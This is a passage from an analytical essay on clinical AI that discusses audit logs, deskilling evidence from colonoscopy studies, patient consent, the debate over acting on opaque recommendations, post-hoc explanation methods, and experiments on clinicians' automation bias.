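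The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested the system only on past cases, so they do not know how clinicians would use the log, how long reviews would take or whether patients would benefit. They tested whether the system's confidence scores separated right diagnoses from wrong ones, but not whether diagnoses with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Its predictions of death may partly reflect decisions to limit treatment that doctors had already recorded. The system also uses radiologists' reports, not the images themselves.

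The log has other weaknesses. The system answered an average of 233 questions per diagnosis, so 40 patients a day would add more than 9,000 entries. Staff could consult these after something went wrong, but nobody could read them all as they arrived. Repeating a question also requires the original model. When the researchers tried two other models in its place, overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy for inflamed gallbladders rose from 78% to 81% with one and to 88% with the other. A hospital that replaced and deleted the original model could no longer find out how it would have responded to different evidence.

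The software's logs don't contain the clinician's reasons. Sánchez supports a recommendation by Sokol, who writes on professional ethics, that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an output, and give a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. This would help in the sepsis case, where one sentence might show that the doctor had examined the patient and found another cause for his fever. But a nurse with 40 alerts in a shift would either stop checking patients in order to write or paste in the same sentence each time. Hospitals would do better to require reasons only when a decision is hard to reverse or the clinician overrides the system.

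### The reply that medicine has always used notes

One could reply that none of this is new. Doctors have always written things down because memory is unreliable, and nobody thinks less of a doctor for checking the chart. Looking up a dose is safer for the patient than relying on memory.

This is right about past outputs, because a log made at the time is better evidence than anyone's recollection. The problem arises only when the hospital fails to keep one. The same point is mostly right about medical knowledge, as long as the doctor knows enough to use the reference.

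This argument is less convincing for summaries of a patient's record. When a doctor reads a colleague's note, someone who met the patient has decided what mattered, and she can often phone that person. With a generated summary, no person has made that decision. Writing a short note also helps the doctor who writes it, because she has to work out what is important and will probably remember some of it the next morning. If software writes the note and she signs it, she may not have thought the case through.

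The reply does not work at all for skill, because a doctor who has written down what she knows about polyps still has to be able to spot one.

### Doing the task without the system

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's skill through reliance on a system. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, made the general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators need practice to keep the skills for taking over, and automation removes the opportunity to practice. Operators also have to step in when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

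She also warned that automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have this experience. Similarly, a hospital might see no problem until its older doctors retire. She suggested that operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or practise on simulators.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021.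 The date then determined whether the tool was used, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and focused when it is off.

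Other explanations are plausible. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The patients were also different, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of them had come for a colonoscopy. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean (the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones).

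On days when the tool was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below their rate before AI arrived, though the difference could be chance. This is also puzzling, because such tools had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average in 20 earlier randomised trials. A busier clinic or lower-risk patients could explain the result, since either would reduce detection with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain it, if doctors had become less attentive on all days. Budzyń and colleagues propose that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the tools' benefits, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already got worse. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

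Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian rates count polyps of at least 5 mm, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

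| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool. Their rate was 36.3% afterward, but the apparent lasting gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Three doctors with below-average detection rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed in any phase. They may have had little to lose, since the tool had not helped them. The study's confidence interval is also wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23% in the experienced group, nearly as large as the Polish one.

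The two studies also measured different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the tool is gone. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up a system, but less so for one whose system crashes. Its doctors, like the Polish ones, would have to work unaided while still used to the help, which is the case that worried Bainbridge.

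Other evidence points against lasting harm. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors, in which those with high detection rates continued to improve at colonoscopies without AI and those with low rates did not change significantly. But doctors can improve through experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, however, raises the concern that the tools may hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without them.

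Sánchez seems right to class the Polish finding as a signal, a result that justifies more research but does not establish the effect. But hospitals don't need to wait for certainty to adopt Bainbridge's remedy, because regular sessions without the tool take few resources and would also show whether detection was falling. If the tool really helps, patients examined during those sessions would miss its benefit. For patients of experienced doctors in Norway, that loss was apparently close to zero, and a supervisor could also watch examinations done by trainees.

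### Personal integrity and consent

The colonoscopy studies also show how little say patients may have in how their data are used. In Poland, the trial that supplied the AI tool did not need patients' consent, because the device was approved and the aim was to improve a health service. The review board exempted the deskilling study from review because it used no identifying information. In Norway, the data came from a national register that includes patients unless they opt out, which staff told them in writing, whereas the doctors had to give informed consent to the use of their own data. These arrangements are defensible, since the risk to patients was small and the research may help others.

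Personal integrity here means a person's control over what others know about them and how others use that knowledge. Forgetting used to partly protect it. A patient who told a doctor about a period of heavy drinking could expect the doctor to forget it eventually and the paper file to stay in one clinic. A system that searches the whole record can show the remark to a surgeon 20 years later, when neither the patient nor the first doctor remembers the conversation. Sometimes the surgeon needs to know, because heavy drinking affects bleeding and recovery, but the patient no longer has any say in whether the surgeon finds out.

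Combining data also produces information that the patient never gave anyone. Sánchez describes a commercial program that used patients' past health costs to estimate how ill they were and identify who should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation that used illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Patients who agree to let a hospital keep their bills have not agreed to this use of them and have no reason to expect it.

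Consent normally means that a person knows what they are agreeing to, which is impossible when the hospital does not know what it will do with the data. Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on the records of patients in Boston and at Stanford, whose doctors had written their notes before the system existed. Researchers can remove names from such records, but that prevents only some of the harm, since the program that used health costs would have been just as unfair with anonymous training data. Asking patients again before every new use would respect their choice, but researchers could not reach many of them, and those who answered might differ from those who did not.

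More realistically, patients could consent to a stated range of uses, such as care and research into care, with a right to withdraw and a ban on other uses such as insurance or marketing. Patients could understand this, though they would have to trust whoever decides what falls within the range. Keeping the data in the hospital would also help. The two substitute models in the Decision2Care study ran on a single machine that a hospital could own, so records would not have to go to an outside company, although this would not restrict what data the hospital itself combines.

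Protecting patients' privacy also conflicts with being able to explain decisions to them. A log that lets a family find out why a doctor sent a patient home has to contain the data the system held about the patient at each step, so it is another copy of his most sensitive information. Deleting it early protects his privacy but may leave the family without an answer. Hospitals could keep the logs separate from the ordinary record, open them only to review a case, and delete them once the time for complaints has passed.

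## Whether a clinician must understand a recommendation to act on it

A system is opaque when nobody using it can say why it gave a particular output, even if a log can show what it recommended. Some people think a doctor should never act on such an output, especially when the next step is an irreversible operation. Others point out that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain, and that patients mostly care whether a treatment works.

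### Where opacity comes from

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, since a supplier can make even a simple regression opaque by withholding its weights. The second is lack of training, as when a hospital has the formula but the doctor cannot read it. The third is complexity. If someone stopped a large neural network halfway through a calculation, nobody, including its developers, could say how it had reached that state or what it would do next.

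A law or a contract can end secrecy, and a course or a knowledgeable colleague can make up for missing training, but none of these helps with complexity. Even when a company publishes every parameter of a neural network, users still cannot say why it classified one tumour as a glioma and another as a meningioma. The philosophical dispute is mostly about complexity, and a hospital should be suspicious when a supplier blames complexity for what is actually a trade secret.

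### The argument from justification

The case against acting on opaque recommendations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A responsible clinician must be able to justify a decision about a patient.
2. To justify a decision based on a recommendation, the clinician must know the reasons behind the recommendation.
3. An opaque system gives no reasons.
4. So a clinician who follows an opaque system's recommendation acts irresponsibly.

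Michels (2024) reconstructs the argument in much the same way in *Durán & Jongsma*, a set of teaching notes. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The first premise is plausible only if a justification means good grounds for thinking the decision was right, not a full account of how someone reached it. An experienced nurse may say that a child "looks wrong" without being able to say what she noticed, and a good hospital wants her to speak up anyway. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who object that people expect more transparency from machines than from humans. Doctors usually explain their decisions afterwards, and nobody can inspect what went on in their heads.

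### Whether reliability is enough

If good grounds are enough, the second premise is doubtful, because a record of success can be good grounds. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors justified using both drugs on the grounds that patients got better.

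Explanations have also misled doctors badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Patients are safer when doctors rely on a good trial, even one they can't explain, than on a plausible theory that hasn't been tested. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its doctors can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed whose illness the more accurate system would have caught.

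Durán and Jongsma develop this thought into a position called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Oncologists may believe that a dose is right if they have evidence that the program is reliable, and this evidence can take four forms:

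- comparing the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- checking whether the results depend on quirks of the model
- the record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that a program may be reliable in one place and time but not in others. They imagine a model that learns to predict severe cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the model still predicts severe cancer, so some patients have unnecessary surgery. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment. They also point out that many models change, whereas aspirin works the same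 way every year.

Durán and Jongsma partly anticipate this. They note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen. However, they write in one place that reliability does not require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Véliz and colleagues point out this inconsistency.

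People who defend acting on poorly understood recommendations by comparing them to drugs sometimes overlook how much testing drugs undergo. A new drug normally goes through trials that measure what happens to patients, and about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model with little evidence beyond the company's own figures. Anyone who thinks reliability can replace understanding should want hospitals to stop using systems whose reliability nobody has independently tested.

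Durán and Jongsma hold that a program's reliability entitles a doctor to believe its output, and that a doctor needs this to act on the output, but it is not enough. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the output but disagree about which risk is worse, and understanding the program would not settle that.

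### When the doctor and the system disagree

Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a patient has one skin disease, and the software reports 80% confidence in a different one. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask what he had noticed, and one of them might change their mind. An opaque system gives her only a number, which may not be comparable to hers. Neural networks are often overconfident, so diagnoses reported with 80% confidence may be right much less than 80% of the time. She cannot weigh the evidence behind the software's diagnosis, and her authority as an expert depends on being able to do so.

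Following the software can also protect the clinician from blame. If it is wrong, she can point to its good record, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she has ignored evidence without being able to show what was wrong with it. She may therefore defer to the software even when her own diagnosis is better. Doctors already order unnecessary tests for similar reasons, which is known as defensive medicine.

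In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that the problems people attribute to opacity either do not arise or can be solved without explanations. For cases where a doctor and the software disagree, Mishra draws on philosophical work about how to respond when an equally competent person disagrees with you. One proposal is to split the difference, so that a doctor who assigns a probability of 0.3 and an equally good colleague who assigns 0.7 both move to 0.5. Mishra sees more promise in Bayes' theorem, which does not require the doctor to decide whether the software is her equal or her superior.

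In the simplest case, the software says only yes or no. If the doctor's own estimate is *p*, then after a yes it should become

*p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)],

where specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears. Mishra reports that the best imaging models in a 2019 meta-analysis had an average sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 92.5%, slightly better than the best human readers. A doctor who thought that a scan had a 10% chance of showing lung cancer should therefore move to

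0.1 × 0.87 / (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9 × 0.075) = 0.56, or 56%.

If she had started at 1%, she should move to about 10%. In either case, she does not need to know why the software returned a yes.

This answers the charge that a doctor cannot rationally use an unexplained output, but it needs reliable numbers. As Mishra acknowledges, most of the imaging studies used past data, and reviewers judged most of the models to be at high risk of bias. The formula also assumes that the software's errors are unrelated to the doctor's. If an old scar has led both to the same error, the output adds nothing, but the calculation still gives her a probability of 56%.

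A doctor usually has information that the software lacks, such as whether the patient's mother had lung cancer. Mishra suggests that the doctor first reach a judgement using only the information the software had, then compare it with the software's recommendation, and then consider the remaining information. A radiologist working through routine scans could do this, but it would be hard in an emergency. It also does not reduce the pressure to defer to the software. The better the software's record, the harder it is to defend an override that turns out badly. A hospital can reduce this pressure by judging overrides by what the doctor knew at the time, and by refusing to treat agreement with the software as a defence in itself.

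### Reliability and the unusual patient

The accuracy figures in such a calculation are averages. Suppose a program is right about 900 of 1,000 patients in a trial, 20 of whom have had brain surgery that changed how their scans look. Its accuracy is 90%, but it could be right about 892 of the other 980 patients and only 8 of these 20. Researchers could examine the 20 separately, but they could not tell from so few patients whether the true accuracy was nearer 25% or 60%. Many patients are also unusual in ways that nobody recorded.

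Drug trials have the same weakness, and doctors routinely prescribe for patients the trials left out. But doctors often know enough about a drug to tell which differences between a patient and the trial participants matter. Nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood, but doctors know that the kidneys clear it, so they are careful with a patient whose kidneys are failing. A doctor using an opaque model cannot reason like this, because she does not know which features of the scan affected the output. This is the best reason for wanting an explanation, and the comparison with aspirin does not address it.

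A doctor who knows what information the model uses and which patients the researchers tested it on can still recognise many of the cases where its record doesn't apply. For example, a model tested only on adults has no record in children. So the second premise is false as it stands, but a weaker version is true: to justify following a recommendation, a doctor needs either good evidence that the system is reliable for patients like the one she is treating or her own reasons to follow it.

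### How after-the-fact explanations work

Developers try to overcome the third premise by using a second program to explain an opaque model's outputs. One common method, LIME, explains a single output at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the original model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the patient's real data. The formula shows the doctor how much each factor, such as a high lactate level, added to the predicted risk.

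A hypothetical sepsis model shows how this can mislead. It gives a risk of 0.8 to patients with both a fast heart rate and high lactate, and 0.1 to everyone else. If the explanation program gives equal weight to all four combinations of the two findings, the best formula that adds their effects starts at −0.075 and adds 0.35 for each finding.

| Heart rate | Lactate | Original model | Simple formula |
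|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | High | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Fast | Normal | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| Normal | High | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| Normal | Normal | 0.10 | −0.075 |

In the formula, each finding raises the risk by 0.35, but in the original model neither raises it without the other. A doctor who knows that the patient's heart is racing from pain would subtract 0.35 and still be worried, although the original model would then give its lowest score. The formula also gives the healthiest patients a negative risk, which is impossible. Real programs use more features and concentrate on nearby copies, so they often do better than this. But if a simple formula could reproduce the original model everywhere, the hospital could use the formula instead.

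For scans, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most affected the output. One way to make the map is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A method called SmoothGrad repeats this calculation on copies of the scan with random noise added, then averages the results to get a cleaner map. The map shows which areas the output was sensitive to, but not how the model used them. A bright patch over the edge of a tumour could come from sound or unsound reasoning, and a doctor may assume it was sound.

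Durán and Jongsma object that explanations of this kind only move the problem, because the doctor then needs grounds for trusting the program that explains the first one. Other critics, among them Rudin, want developers to build interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow exactly. Mishra thinks these would probably be less accurate at tasks such as reading images, though researchers dispute how large the loss is. It probably depends on the task, since a simple formula may work for a short list of laboratory values, but nobody has written one that finds a tumour in an image with millions of pixels.

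*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system, make clinicians more accurate when they use it, and help them justify their decisions.

Understanding how a model works can help the people who build and audit it. In one case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept them alive. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but using it to decide who could do without intensive care would have been deadly.

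### Whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice

A doctor at the bedside, unlike an auditor, has to decide whether a particular output is wrong. Véliz and colleagues suggest that transparency might protect doctors from trusting software too much by letting them retrace how it reached a recommendation. Researchers have tested this, and the results are mostly disappointing.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. According to the medical publication *The Hospitalist*, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see an AI model's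 predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Jabbour and colleagues found that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop. The explanations showed evidence of the error on screen, but the clinicians mostly failed to use it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

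Neurosurgeons gained little accuracy from heat maps in a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the software's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance. The readings followed one another, so a second look at the scans might account for some of the gain from the prediction.

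The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of the total, at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, participants who were not clinicians liked and trusted one kind of explanation more than others, but trusting an explanation does not help if the advice is wrong. Some favourable studies could not have detected whether people trusted wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases in which the advice was correct.

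Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which a doctor might find easier to check than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, and wrote the diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without help, and the other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: an answer without explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

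| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. Doctors did so more often with the reasoning than with the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing.

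The comparison with the bare answer does not support the conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw none. They did better partly because their version of GPT-4 was right more often, and partly because they were more willing to follow it when it was right. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. The format had the least chance to matter in those cases, so it is still unclear whether showing the reasoning helped in itself.

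The step-by-step version was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the rate for wrong advice also rests on very little data. A better model than GPT-4 would make fewer mistakes, but it might explain them more convincingly. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. It is useful for a doctor to check that the reasoning is sound, but she may still not know why the system gave that answer.

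A hospital therefore should not count an explanation as a safeguard until someone has tested it on wrong outputs. A warning that the system has performed poorly on children or on patients who have had surgery may help a doctor more than a heat map does.

### What a patient can be told

Informed consent requires a doctor to explain a treatment's likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives. Durán and Jongsma argue that an opaque algorithm need not prevent this, because the patient needs an explanation of the treatment, not of the algorithm. They want systems to present a ranking of suitable treatments instead of a single recommendation, with information about risks and side effects. They argue that when a patient has no say in her treatment, the cause is a lack of choice, which could also occur with a transparent system.

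Véliz and colleagues are less confident, because a program that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is acceptable or how much a longer life is worth. If neither the doctor nor the patient can find these assumptions, the patient cannot object to them.

Developers can disclose what they chose a model to predict even if nobody can follow its calculation. A doctor can then tell a patient with a tumour near the speech areas of her brain that the software ranks treatments by survival. If she would rather keep her speech than gain a few months, she knows to give the ranking less weight. Values are harder to disclose when they come from the training data. A model trained on surgeons' past decisions reflects their judgement about which risks are worth taking, which they may never have written down. The doctor can then say only whose decisions the model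 was trained on.

The doctor can also tell the patient how often the software is right for people like her, what it leaves out, and whether the doctor agrees with it. Plain numbers help. A patient who hears that a sepsis alert has gone off may assume she has sepsis, and should know that at some hospitals about seven in eight flagged patients do not.

Clinicians can usually discuss a prediction properly with the patient. A surgeon might say that the software puts the chance of an aggressive tumour at 80%, that this figure has held up in tests on similar patients, and that at such a risk she would operate soon because the tumour could grow into the speech areas. Although she cannot explain how the software reached 80%, she can explain why the figure matters and why she would act on it. The patient can question each step of her reasoning and might reasonably decide to wait for a biopsy.

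If the software only recommends operating, and the surgeon has no reason to agree beyond its record, the patient can learn the odds but not what the operation is supposed to achieve in her case. She then has little to weigh against the risk of losing her speech. She could still rationally agree if the record were very good, much as people accept drugs whose mechanism is unknown, but she has to know that the record is the only reason. The surgeon may be tempted to offer a heat map or a plausible story of her own as an explanation, and the patient would then consent for a reason that may be false. It would be more honest to tell the patient that the software recommends the operation and that nobody can explain why.

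## Whether clinicians catch the system's errors

Even a system with an excellent record gives some wrong outputs, and hospitals mostly rely on clinicians to notice them. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that this assumes people review AI outputs effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. One reason is automation bias, which can lead a clinician to act on wrong advice, such as by giving unneeded antibiotics after a false sepsis alert. It can also lead her to miss something the system did not flag, such as a small bleed on a head scan.

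To measure either error, researchers usually give clinicians outputs the researchers know are wrong and count how often the clinicians go along with them.

### Acting on wrong advice

Sánchez describes a well-known 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

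| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading, so some of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may come from the help that right ones gave. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a much higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so in an ordinary clinic.

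Doctors may not trust machines more than they trust each other. In another experiment Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount. But a software error can mislead many more doctors than the few who would ask a mistaken colleague, because it can recur in every hospital that uses the system.

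Language models write fluently, which might make errors in their advice harder to spot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial to test this with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could optionally consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

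The physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians with flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These differences probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed set came with sound advice and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

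A doctor who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to each consultation and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors saw only in a randomly chosen subset. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

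A large share of the agreement with wrong advice in this study was not automation bias. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the harm, although it was not statistically significant. Experiments that count only how often doctors agree with a wrong output will overstate automation bias, particularly in difficult cases, where people and software tend to make the same mistakes.

### Missing what the system did not flag

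There is less evidence about missed findings. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations, once with AI prompts and once without, while a camera tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong.

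The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose examinations on which the AI made many errors. The result is still worrying because, as with a fact left out of a summary, the clinician sees nothing on the screen to question.

### Noticing that a system is unreliable

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that many clinicians who miss a system's individual errors also fail to notice, even after repeated errors, that the system is not working.

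Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to imagine using an unproven drug to treat patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. The physicians saw one patient at a time, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

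| | Drug works equally in both groups | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment decisions made it harder to notice that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who only compared the two groups' recovery rates would have thought the labels were right. In the second experiment, the two groups recovered equally often, but a physician who remembered the patients who had recovered after she gave them the drug would have counted about 16 "highly sensitive" ones and 8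 others. To discover that the drug was useless, she had to compare treated patients with untreated ones.

The same thing could happen on a ward where flagged patients get more attention and therefore do better. But Vinas and colleagues acknowledge another reading of their results. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. They may also have assumed that someone had validated the AI. These reasons could justify giving the drug according to the labels, at least at first, but they do not explain why the physicians rated a useless drug as moderately effective after seeing 60 outcomes.

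The experiment also had no comparison group with labels from another source, so it cannot show that the physicians believed the labels because they came from an AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, ordinary internet users made the same mistakes with labels that were not presented as AI-based. The participants in the 2026 experiments were self-described physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

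Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students with an AI system that gradually failed. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of the AI's recommendations. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

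The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong by the end, so participants must have caught 58% of its errors. But half of the participants had also classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly as the AI got worse. After the first ten recordings, unaided answers were more accurate than those given with the AI's help.

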